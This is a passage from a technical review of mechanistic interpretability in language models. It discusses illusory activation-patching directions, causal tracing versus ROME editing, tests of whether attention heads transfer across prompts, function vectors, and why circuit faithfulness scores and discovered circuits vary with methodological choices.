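| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, −1) | −1 |

Patching the whole activation has no effect, although patching one direction within it does.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They looked for the signal that determines which of the two positions the name movers avoid, by training a direction to change the answer when patched. They did this for the MLP in layer 8, which had contributed little to the task in earlier experiments, and for the residual stream just after that layer, which the signal has to pass through. The table gives the share of the model's logit difference that each patch removed. A share above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

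| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the part that has no effect downstream | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. (Every part of the stream has some effect, so the researchers removed the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries.) In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence anything by itself, and patching the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist even if the MLP has learned nothing about names.

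Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information, and they made three main objections.

One test removes the part of a direction that has no effect downstream. Wu and colleagues applied it to a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an example. The network copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, which is always 0, so the third unit carries the signal. When they patched the third unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output was correctly 5. After they removed the part with no effect downstream, the output was only 1.8, so the test rejected a direction that everyone considers good.

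That result depends on leaving the remaining vector at less than half its original length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling the remaining vector to that length brings the output back to 5. However, the direction that Makelov and colleagues designed to be illusory then also passes the test. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the good direction's result. The test does not separate the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is not a general definition of a misleading direction.

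Wu and colleagues also objected that the MLP patch barely changed what the model did. It made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, against 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. A large relative change in the logit difference can leave every answer the same. For instance, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the model's preference without changing its choice. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one of them may matter even if patching it alone doesn't reverse the answer.

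The third objection is to an experiment on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. A direction fitted this way only has to produce one particular answer and probably would not work for other facts. The experiment with names doesn't have this problem because it used new names and sentences for testing.

Despite their argument over the word, both groups find the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither thinks the MLP in that layer is a meaningful source of it. Makelov and colleagues accept that it is mathematically possible to describe the MLP as containing two real signals that cancel, but they consider this less likely, partly because the random weights gave the same kind of result. Either way, an effect from one direction is weak evidence if patching the whole component does nothing.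 Reporting how many answers change on prompts not used in the training would also have shown that the MLP result was weak.

This exact problem is probably less common within attention heads than within MLPs. Each MLP in GPT-2 small reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. A head expands 64 numbers to 768, which normally loses no information. Later components can still be unaffected by some of what a head writes.

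Failing to control the model through one head also doesn't show that the head is uninvolved. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each layer-8 head separately, none could switch the model's answer. A direction in the combined output of the layer's attention switched it in about 48% of cases. Leaving out head 6 or head 10, two of the S-inhibition heads, reduced this success rate most, so these heads matter.

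### Where a fact is and where editing it works

Research on editing facts in a model gave an early warning about the argument from control. ROME, a 2022 editing method, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that, for example, the model places a Spanish university in Sweden. Causal tracing, which is activation patching with noise added to the subject's name, identified which layers to edit. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that those layers stored the facts.

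*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this held for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. If editing works by replacing what a layer stores, an edit to layer 6 should succeed best for the facts that causal tracing finds there. The correlation between edit success and the tracing effect at layer 6 was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

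They also tried to predict an edit's success from the layer and the tracing result. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Changing the task to erasing or strengthening a fact made little difference. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore a fact from a noisy prompt, much as causal tracing does, and there it explained about 3% more of the variation.

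The weak correlation may be partly due to how well the edits worked. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation among facts to explain. This success is also the main problem for the argument from control, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at the layer where a researcher expected the fact is very weak evidence that the layer stores it. Hase and colleagues suggested that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. They did not reject the tracing results, but concluded that causal tracing and editing answer different questions.

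Makelov and colleagues later offered an explanation for why edits work in so many places. They showed that in the middle and later layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on one direction in the MLP's activation. When they removed the part of that direction that has no downstream effect, the intervention almost completely stopped working. The edit could therefore create a new route to the false answer without replacing a stored fact. That is acceptable when the goal is to change the model, but it undermines a successful edit as evidence that the fact was stored there.

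More recent results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared causal tracing with editing in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that causal tracing ranked highest were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where tracing found little. Other methods of locating facts agreed closely with causal tracing in both models, so an unusual tracing result doesn't explain the difference. LLaDA's high correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because they compared individual facts, while these correlations compare whole layers.

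The layer where causal tracing locates a fact can depend on the prompt's wording. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a single layer is too precise a location for a fact.

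### When many sets of heads give the same repair

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, reports an extreme case in which many different interventions had the same effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered that 9.8 is bigger than 9.11 when the prompt had a simple format, but always failed when the same question was in a question-and-answer format. Sandoval copied the activity of attention heads in layer 10 from the successful run into the failing one. Copying all 32 heads corrected the answer, and so did copying any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads. Copying seven or fewer even-numbered heads failed, and copying odd-numbered heads never helped.

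Sandoval concludes that the even heads handle numerical comparison, but the repair is better evidence for a weaker claim, that something in layer 10's attention affects how the model handles the format. A researcher who had tried only one set of eight heads would have found a perfect repair, and could have concluded that those eight were the mechanism. The same reasoning would support that conclusion for any of the 12,870 sets of eight that can be chosen from the 16. Copying in the opposite direction caused the error, which also supports the weaker claim.

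The numbering of heads within a layer is largely arbitrary. In this model, heads share keys and values in groups of four, and swapping two heads in the same group, along with their weights, would leave every output unchanged. Each group contains two even and two odd heads, so it is hard to see why training would make even heads work differently from odd ones. A coding error seems worth ruling out first, especially since the paper reports both 0% and 100% success for single even heads.

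The evidence is also narrower than the 1,000 successful trials suggest. Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, which makes it choose its most probable token every time, so repeating the same prompt adds almost no information. Only two of five pairs of numbers produced the error in the question-and-answer format, and the repair worked for one of those two.

Comparing chosen heads with random ones can show whether the choice matters, but one random set is not enough. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied heads that attend to the relevant part of an image in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They used twelve selection methods, each of which picked 100 heads. To test whether the heads control the model's answer, they showed the model four photographs in a grid and forced the heads to attend either to the photograph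 with the right answer or to a wrong one. They measured how much more probable the right answer was when the heads attended to the right photograph.

None of the twelve chosen sets did clearly better than random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so the same chosen heads could look useless or remarkably effective depending on which random set they were compared with. According to Kadir and Sonntag, two earlier studies of such heads each used only one random set.

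Preventing the heads from attending to the image gave a clearer result. For two of the twelve sets, this lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more when the image showed the answer than when it didn't. The effect was 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 matched random sets. The model therefore depends on these heads more than on others, even though they are no better for steering. The steering forced almost all of each head's attention to the image onto one photograph. Weaker steering might distinguish the sets better.

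Stöhr and colleagues' study of spatial relations (left/right, above/below and front/behind) makes a better case for a link between a head's control over behaviour and its normal function. They selected heads the model depends on before trying to improve its behaviour. To do this, they ranked heads by their recovery scores and found the smallest group whose removal eliminated at least 90% of the logit difference. This group typically had one head in Gemma 3, seven in Ministral 3 and twelve in InternVL 3.5, at most about 1% of the heads in each model's language part.

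Amplifying the same number of random heads did not reproduce the accuracy gains from amplifying these heads. However, the results from Qwen3-VL-8B show that the strength of this comparison depends on the number of random sets tried and whether their heads were matched by layer to the amplified ones. The effect also varied by task. In Ministral, the F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, rose by 20.4 points for left and right in pictures of flat shapes but fell by 2.3 points for above and below in pictures of solid objects.

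Together with the removal results, the gains strengthen the case that the model normally uses these heads' information about position, but they don't show that the heads compute it. Most of the heads are in the middle or late layers, where they could be passing on a comparison from earlier components. Stöhr and colleagues also tested whether the heads were sufficient by replacing the outputs of all but the top-ranked heads with averages. They had to keep between 71% and 100% of the heads to recover more than half of the logit difference.

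## Does a head do the same job in a different prompt?

A claim about a head's role implies predictions about how the head will behave in untested prompts. If a head carries the instruction to add, inserting its output into a subtraction question should push the model towards adding. Quirke tested predictions like this in three language models, and they failed for every head tested. Other researchers have successfully moved signals between prompts, so it matters exactly what failed here.

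### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke separates four findings that researchers often merge into a single claim about a head's role:

| Finding | Experiment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the head and measure the damage | What the head contributes |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier to read the task from the head's output | Whether the model uses that information |
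| Repair within the same prompt | Remove the head, then restore its own output at some token positions | What the restored output contains |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Insert the head's output from one question into a question that asks for a different computation | Whether the result holds for other prompts and components |

Quirke tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The five tasks, with 25 questions each, were arithmetic, comparing numbers, identifying properties of numbers such as odd or prime, choosing the earlier or later of two dates, and adding or subtracting hours on a clock. A sixth set of questions, about facts, brought the total to 18 combinations of model and task. For each combination, Quirke selected the five heads whose removal damaged that task most relative to the other tasks. The damage was clearly selective in 13 of the 18. The full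 transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations without factual questions, including every model and each of the five tasks at least once.

### A clock-time head and its control

On the clock questions in Qwen, removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which cuts its probability by about 85%. The largest loss on any other task was 0.486 nats. Quirke then removed only the leading head and restored its output at some positions. Restoring it across the question undid 82% of the damage, compared with 6% across the answer. The head therefore matters mainly while the model processes the question, which is when the model has to register whether to add or subtract.

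Suppose the target question asks for the time two hours before 5:00, and the source question asks for the time two hours after. If the head carries the instruction to add, inserting its output from the source should make 7:00 more probable in the target. In Quirke's experiment, moving the head's output from addition questions to subtraction questions raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209, which more than triples its probability. Without a control, this increase would suggest that the head had transferred the instruction to add.

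For the control, the source and target questions ask for the same computation but differ in other ways. The source might ask for the time one hour before 9:00. Moving an instruction to subtract into a question that already asks for subtraction shouldn't change the operation, yet the source's answer rose by 1.338. If the head carried the operation, changing the operation should have produced the larger effect. The difference was

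$$1.209 - 1.338 = -0.129$$

so there is no sign that the operation added anything. Answers in the wrong format also became more probable along with the source's answer. Quirke concludes that the head moves broad information about the source question. Its position in the model fits this conclusion, because a head in the first layer can draw only on the starting vectors of the words.

The control refutes the claim that the head carries "add", but the model still needs the head. Quirke gives no confidence intervals for these transfer results, so the small negative difference isn't good evidence of a real effect. In event ordering, the equivalent control would move a head's output from one "before" question to another about different events.

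None of the other heads transferred a computation either. Quirke highlights eight single heads or groups of heads that repaired at least 70% of the damage when restored across the question. Moving their outputs between questions had almost no effect, pushed the answer the wrong way, or did no more than the controls. In Mistral's date task, the closest of the five to event ordering, restoring the leading head repaired all of the damage, but moving its output between questions raised the log-probability of the source question's answer by 0.001 and changed no answers.

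However, this date head may never have distinguished "before" from "after". A classifier using the outputs of all five selected heads identified a question's task in 93% of cases. Using the leading head alone, it identified the requested computation in only 56% of cases, while guessing between two options would give about 50%. This head is therefore not a good example of readable information that fails to transfer.

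An extra experiment on Qwen provides a better one. The model had to work out expressions such as (a + b) × c or (a − b) × c, and the choice between plus and minus was easy to read from the residual stream. To try to switch the operation, Quirke added the direction that separated plus from minus. The model never gave the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate had an upper limit of 10.9%, which rules out a large effect, although for one of the two switches the intervention barely affected the model's output.

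### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

When Quirke compared the selected heads with random heads from the same layers, the random heads separated the tasks at least as well. So being able to read the task from a head's output doesn't even distinguish that head from others in its layer.

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, compared the information a probe can read from a model with the information the model uses to answer questions such as how many days lie between 15 March and 22 June. They worked mainly on the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe read dates from one layer almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, but removing the directions the probe used lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. They also used a learned search to find directions in the same layer that the answers depended on. Removing four directions found this way lowered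 accuracy from 42% to zero.

The average angle between the probe's directions and those found by the search was about 88°. For two random planes in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, one would expect

$$\arccos\sqrt{2/2304} \approx 88.3^\circ$$

Almost any two planes in so large a space are nearly perpendicular, so an angle near 90° means the probe was no closer to the directions that mattered than a random choice would be. A probe could even read dates from an untrained Pythia 1.4B, with an $R^2$ of 0.956. Different dates enter the network as different tokens, and random weights preserve much of that difference, so a probe can read the dates even though the network can't yet use them.

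The results for the other directions need more caution. The search looked for directions whose removal does damage, so the damage from removing them is expected, and random directions are a weak comparison for trained ones. The effect was still fairly specific, since the average loss on 240 prompts unrelated to calendars was about a twelfth as large. The model may also keep other copies of the date that survive when the probe's directions are removed. None of this justifies inferring from a probe's accuracy that the model uses the signal. Fadnavis and colleagues found the same pattern in all four models they tested, which had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

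### Could the transfer test have succeeded?

A failed transfer is informative only if the test can detect a signal that does transfer. In the first of Quirke's two positive controls, Qwen had to compare numbers, but the prompt didn't specify which comparison to make. Adding a vector that represented one of the comparisons raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, adding the same vector left the rate at zero.

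The second control used a tiny transformer that Quirke trained to add and subtract. One of three training runs produced a compact signal for the operation. Adding that signal made the model switch operations in 94% of cases, up from 4%, while the strongest random push made it switch in 33%. The other two runs produced no strong signal of this kind, so they were not useful for testing the method.

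The failed transfers required a single head to override an explicit instruction in a full-sized model, and neither control includes such a case. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that no transferable signal exists. MLPs, groups of heads or other directions in the residual stream might carry one, and larger models might behave differently. The result is evidence against inferring transfer from the other three findings, but it is much weaker evidence about how models select an operation.

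### A signal that does transfer

The vector in the first control came from a line of work with much better results. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts containing several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many such prompts. They then inserted this average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, and recorded how much more probable the right answer became. In GPT-J, they kept the ten heads with the largest effects across tasks and summed their averages:

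$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{h}^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of ten heads, $\bar{h}^{\,t}$ is a head's average output on task $t$, and $v_t$ is the function vector for that task.

Adding this vector to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the models answered correctly when they had ten normal examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When a sentence stopped right after saying that a word "means", GPT-J gave the word's opposite in 55.2% of cases, up from 1.5%.

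This supports the role claim that the heads together indicate which task to perform but don't perform it themselves. One vector produces different opposites for different words, and adding it in the late layers has little effect, so later parts of the model must perform the task. The experiment was also easier to pass than Quirke's, because averaging over many prompts removes the details of any one of them, the vector combines several heads, and the receiving prompt contains no competing instruction.

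Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that these vectors depend heavily on the format of the prompt. They took function vectors for seven relations, including opposites, from open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. They then used the vectors for opposites to steer Llama 3.1 70B on a prompt that mixed opposites with French translation and ended with "salty":

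| Source of the vector | Largest effect of the function vector | Largest effect of the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | The start of a French word for "sweet", up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The concept vectors in the last column come from different heads, which Opiełka and colleagues chose because their outputs were similar for the same relation across formats. In all four models, none of the five best heads by this measure were among the five best function-vector heads. Concept vectors transferred more consistently, but they were ineffective when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem able to strengthen a task that is already present but not to start one.

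Patching from one prompt format into another still identified the same function-vector heads. These heads therefore do a similar job across formats, but their output depends on the format. For example, "signals opposites in a multiple-choice question" would describe one of their outputs better than "signals opposites".

Which heads count as function-vector heads also depends on the selection method and the stage of training. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on a task departs from their usual output, and on one task its top ten included only two of the heads that patching selects. Yin and Steinhardt followed heads through training and found that many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads and later lost most of that behaviour. A claim about a head's role may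 therefore be true at only some stages of training. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to induce tasks in Gemma 3 without examples.

A vector can also transfer a different task from the one intended. *The Imposters Among Us*, a forum post, describes function vectors for moving a month forward by a fixed number, so that a shift of three turns February into May. Adding the vectors to Llama-3.2-3B raised its accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26. But when the examples had used only four months, the vectors mostly made the model name a neighbouring month, whatever the intended shift. In the most extreme set, 95% of the outputs were neighbours. A neighbouring month is sometimes right when the shift is one or eleven, which raised the average and made the problem harder to see. The evidence covers one model and one kind of task,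 but it is a good reason to check which answers a transfer produces as well as how many are right.

### Heads that work in more than one task

Researchers can also check whether a model uses the same heads for another task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the task with Mary and John to one in which the model reads about three coloured objects and must name the colour of one. In GPT-2 Medium, 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%) were the same. Both tasks used heads that detect a repeated word and heads that copy a word into the answer.

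The main difference was in the heads that control where the copying heads attend. In the task with names, the S-inhibition heads do this. They were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and slightly harmed the answer. When Merullo and colleagues forced three S-inhibition heads and a negative name mover to attend only to the wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

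The researchers had to know the right answer to choose those colours, so the gain in accuracy is unsurprising. The effect on the copying heads is better evidence. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the account of the other task. The connection between the two kinds of head therefore works in both tasks, although the model doesn't use it properly in one of them.

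Two kinds of prompt can also share heads simply because they call for the same form of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that heads selected on symbolic prompts also had some effect on prompts in ordinary language. Both kinds of prompt ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might handle the answer rather than the evidence for it. Event-ordering questions with yes-or-no answers have the same problem.

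### The right answer by another route

Changing a prompt can also reveal that a circuit succeeds for a different reason from the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added sentences such as "Mary was happy" to the Mary and John prompts, so that discarding the repeated name no longer gave a clear answer. Wang and colleagues had tried similar prompts on the full model, but Nainani and colleagues also tested the circuit. The logit differences were:

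| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.484 | 3.119 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.118 | 2.722 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.227 | 3.174 |

The circuit outperformed the model it was meant to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the mean ablation of everything outside the circuit. The original circuit detects repetition only at the second "John", because that was the only repeated name in the original prompts. The ablation therefore removed the connections the model would use to detect that "Mary" was repeated too. As a result, the circuit avoided "John" every time and got the right answer, while the full model received conflicting signals.

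Searches for new circuits on the altered prompts found all the original heads again, with extra connections from the added words. The claims about single heads held up better on these prompts than the description of the whole algorithm did.

### Attention patterns that predict without causing

A head's behaviour can predict what a model will do on new inputs even if the model doesn't rely on the head. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones, and the other also requires correct nesting. The string "())(" satisfies only the first rule, and the models saw no strings like it in training.

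Some heads marked the places where more brackets had closed than opened, which is the information needed to apply the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer models that had such a head on familiar strings, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on new ones. The pattern also helped predict the rule followed by models that Li and colleagues had set aside for testing.

They then made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. For one type of marking head, this made the models follow the nesting rule *more* often, so these heads had been reducing how often the models followed the rule they predicted. A quarter of these heads also favoured different positions when the strings changed. In a second experiment, 79 models turned English statements into questions, and removing the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

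A pattern like this is useful for forecasting when many similar models are available for comparison, but it doesn't support a claim about a head's role. Li and colleagues call the reversal in the bracket task a "proof of existence" and don't present it as a general rule. In their experiments, equalising attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect was only weakly correlated with the effect on new strings (0.24). A researcher who removes a head only on familiar prompts could therefore dismiss one that the model depends on for other prompts.

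## How far can faithfulness scores be trusted?

Wang and colleagues' circuit for sentences about Mary and John had a faithfulness score of 87%, the share of the model's logit difference that remained when only the circuit worked normally. Such a score depends not only on the circuit but also on how the researchers disabled everything else and how they averaged the results. Even with careful measurement, another circuit might score just as well.

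### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that go into every faithfulness score. They include what replaces the disabled activations, at which token positions, and whether to disable whole components or single connections, as in path patching. No two of seven well-known studies made the same six choices.

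Miller and colleagues then scored the Mary and John circuit again with different settings. Disabling connections instead of heads raised the score substantially. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when components were disabled at every token position instead of only at the positions the circuit leaves out. Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Others scored below 0%, meaning that the circuit put the wrong name ahead. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. The test that best matches this description gave a median well over 100%, so it is hard to treat 87% as *the* faithfulness of the circuit.

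Simple arithmetic explains part of the gap between mean and resample ablation. Suppose a model's logit difference on "before" questions is 4.0, with 2.4 coming from a proposed circuit and 1.6 from everything else, and suppose that these contributions simply add up. On the matching "after" questions, both contributions change sign. The circuit then gets these scores:

| What replaces the other components' outputs | Their contribution | Logit difference | Share of 4.0 |
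|---|---|---|---|
| Their average over both kinds of question | 0 | 2.4 | 60% |
| Their outputs on the opposite question | −1.6 | 0.8 | 20% |

Resample ablation penalises the circuit twice, because the other components stop helping and start pushing towards the wrong answer. The recovery score from activation patching removes the penalty. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use it for whole circuits, with the model's performance on the corrupted and clean prompts as the two ends of the scale:

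$$\frac{0.8-(-4.0)}{4.0-(-4.0)} = 60\%$$

The same circuit in the same experiment therefore scores 20% by one formula and 60% by the other. Neither score is a mistake, but readers can't interpret a score without knowing which formula the researchers used.

Miller and colleagues found an extreme case in a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. The circuit was right 0% of the time with resample ablation, which always took the replacement activations from an athlete in a different sport, but it did much better with mean ablation. The circuit's discoverers only wanted to locate where recall happens, so the 0% score doesn't refute them.

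The faithfulness score also depends on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher score, because the model's logit difference, which is the denominator, is tiny on some prompts. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, that prompt scores 10,100%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts that scored tens of thousands of percent. The median would avoid this problem, but scores also varied widely within the middle half of the prompts, so the circuit imitates the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

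Scores far above 100% also occur in other work. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match, for a circuit that handles one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence. Such a circuit performs better than the full model but imitates it poorly, probably because it leaves out components that work against the answer.

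### The replacement helps to define the task

Miller and colleagues tested whether some settings are correct and the others are errors. They used models built with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the creators know exactly what the model computes. One program calculates, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the string "y, x, z, x, w", the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

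In this model, the program uses one connection from the input to an attention head only to learn each character's position. Resample ablation replaces the connection's signal with the signal from another string. Because the positions are the same in every string, the output doesn't change and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the position information, and the model fails. A circuit without this connection therefore gets a perfect score under resample ablation but fails under zero ablation, even though there is no dispute about what the program does.

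This had already skewed a comparison of automatic methods for finding circuits. An earlier study tested three methods, all based on resample ablation, against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three seemed to miss part of the mechanism. Miller and colleagues tested them against the circuit that resample ablation requires, and made all three work with connections. Each method then recovered that circuit perfectly.

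The choice between zero and mean ablation therefore depends on the research question. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the Mary and John circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name, while mean ablation suits one who only wants to know how the model predicts one name over the other. Differences in score that arise from this choice are less worrying, but the score also changed with the number of prompts used to compute the average, and that number has no obvious connection to the task.

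### Circuits that overlap but behave differently

Researchers sometimes avoid these problems by checking whether a new circuit has the same components as an established one. Hanna and colleagues show why this is a poor substitute. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, so testing each one separately is slow. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of replacing a connection's activation $z$ with its corrupted value $z'$ from the slope of the loss:

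$$\text{estimated effect} = (z'-z)^\top \nabla L$$

If the activation would change by 2 and the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. But if the loss is flat at the starting point and steep further along, the estimate is close to zero and the method misses an important connection. Hanna and colleagues reduced this error by averaging the slope at five points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one.

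A circuit can contain nearly all the right parts and still fail because one is missing. Circuits from the original method had looked good because they shared many components with circuits that people had found by hand, but some didn't work. On a task about matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, the method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections, because they lacked the connection from the input to the first MLP, which the model needs for almost everything.

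Comparisons between tasks have the same weakness. Researchers usually measure the overlap of two circuits $A$ and $B$ with the Jaccard index, the number of parts they share divided by the number of different parts in both together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital city with one for naming a category, such as "gems" for "diamonds". The two circuits' components had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86), mainly because circuits that share almost nothing fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. Overlap did not predict faithfulness in the middle range, where researchers most need guidance.

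### How much a circuit changes when the search is repeated

A faithfulness score also does not measure whether the same search would find the same circuit again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as estimating averages from a sample. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of each connection on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching.

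The variation in the exact effects would not be a serious problem by itself. If a connection's effect has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 0.02. But the search uses a cut-off to turn these averages into a list, and connections with nearly equal averages can fall on different sides of the cut-off each time the search is run. A fast but noisy estimate of the effects makes this worse.

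Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling to measure how much the circuits found by a search vary with the prompts. They drew prompts at random from a dataset, allowing repeats, until they had a new dataset of the same size, then repeated the whole search. They did this 100 times. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, which means two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. The overlap was 0.790 for newly generated prompts and 0.799 for paraphrases. It is odd that new prompts changed the circuits less than resampled old ones. One possible reason is that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, so the search has fewer distinct prompts to use.

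Changing the method had a larger effect. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters, the researchers looked for a circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. They changed two settings, one for combining scores across prompts and one for the replacement activations:

| | Sum of scores, average activations | Median of scores, activations from a corrupted prompt |
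|---|---|---|
| Connections in the circuit | 28 | 10 |
| Prompts on which circuit and model disagree | 19% | 20% |

The two circuits share only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size, but it would have been 0.357 if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

This may be weaker evidence than it looks that two different circuits can do the same job equally well, because the circuits may not be doing much of the job. Five of the seven settings that Méloux and colleagues tried on this task gave circuits with the same error of 20%, although the circuits had anywhere from 10 to 23 connections. That could be the error of a circuit that contributes very little. In the bootstrap experiments, circuits disagreed with the model on 44% of prompts on average. Instability among poor circuits is a good reason to distrust the searches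 that found them, but it is weaker evidence about how much good circuits vary.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap from at least 100 bootstrap samples, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They add that instability doesn't prove that several correct circuits exist, since better estimates or more data might remove some of it.

An apparently high overlap can also be misleading. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared an ordinary transformer that predicts the next step of a logical proof with a version that had 75% of its weights held at zero during training. They ranked the attention heads in each version's circuit and compared the top ten. On problems that both versions solved, the overlap was 0.666, which means that about eight of the ten heads were shared. This seems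 to show that the two versions use largely the same heads.

However, many heads had tied scores, and the software picked among them in list order. Suppose 100 heads tie for ten places in both versions. Taking them in order selects heads 1 to 10 each time, a perfect overlap. Choosing at random would give the lists about one head in common, an overlap of roughly 0.05. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random and changed nothing else, the overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028. On problems that the versions had narrowly failed to solve, it fell from 0.554 to 0.027.

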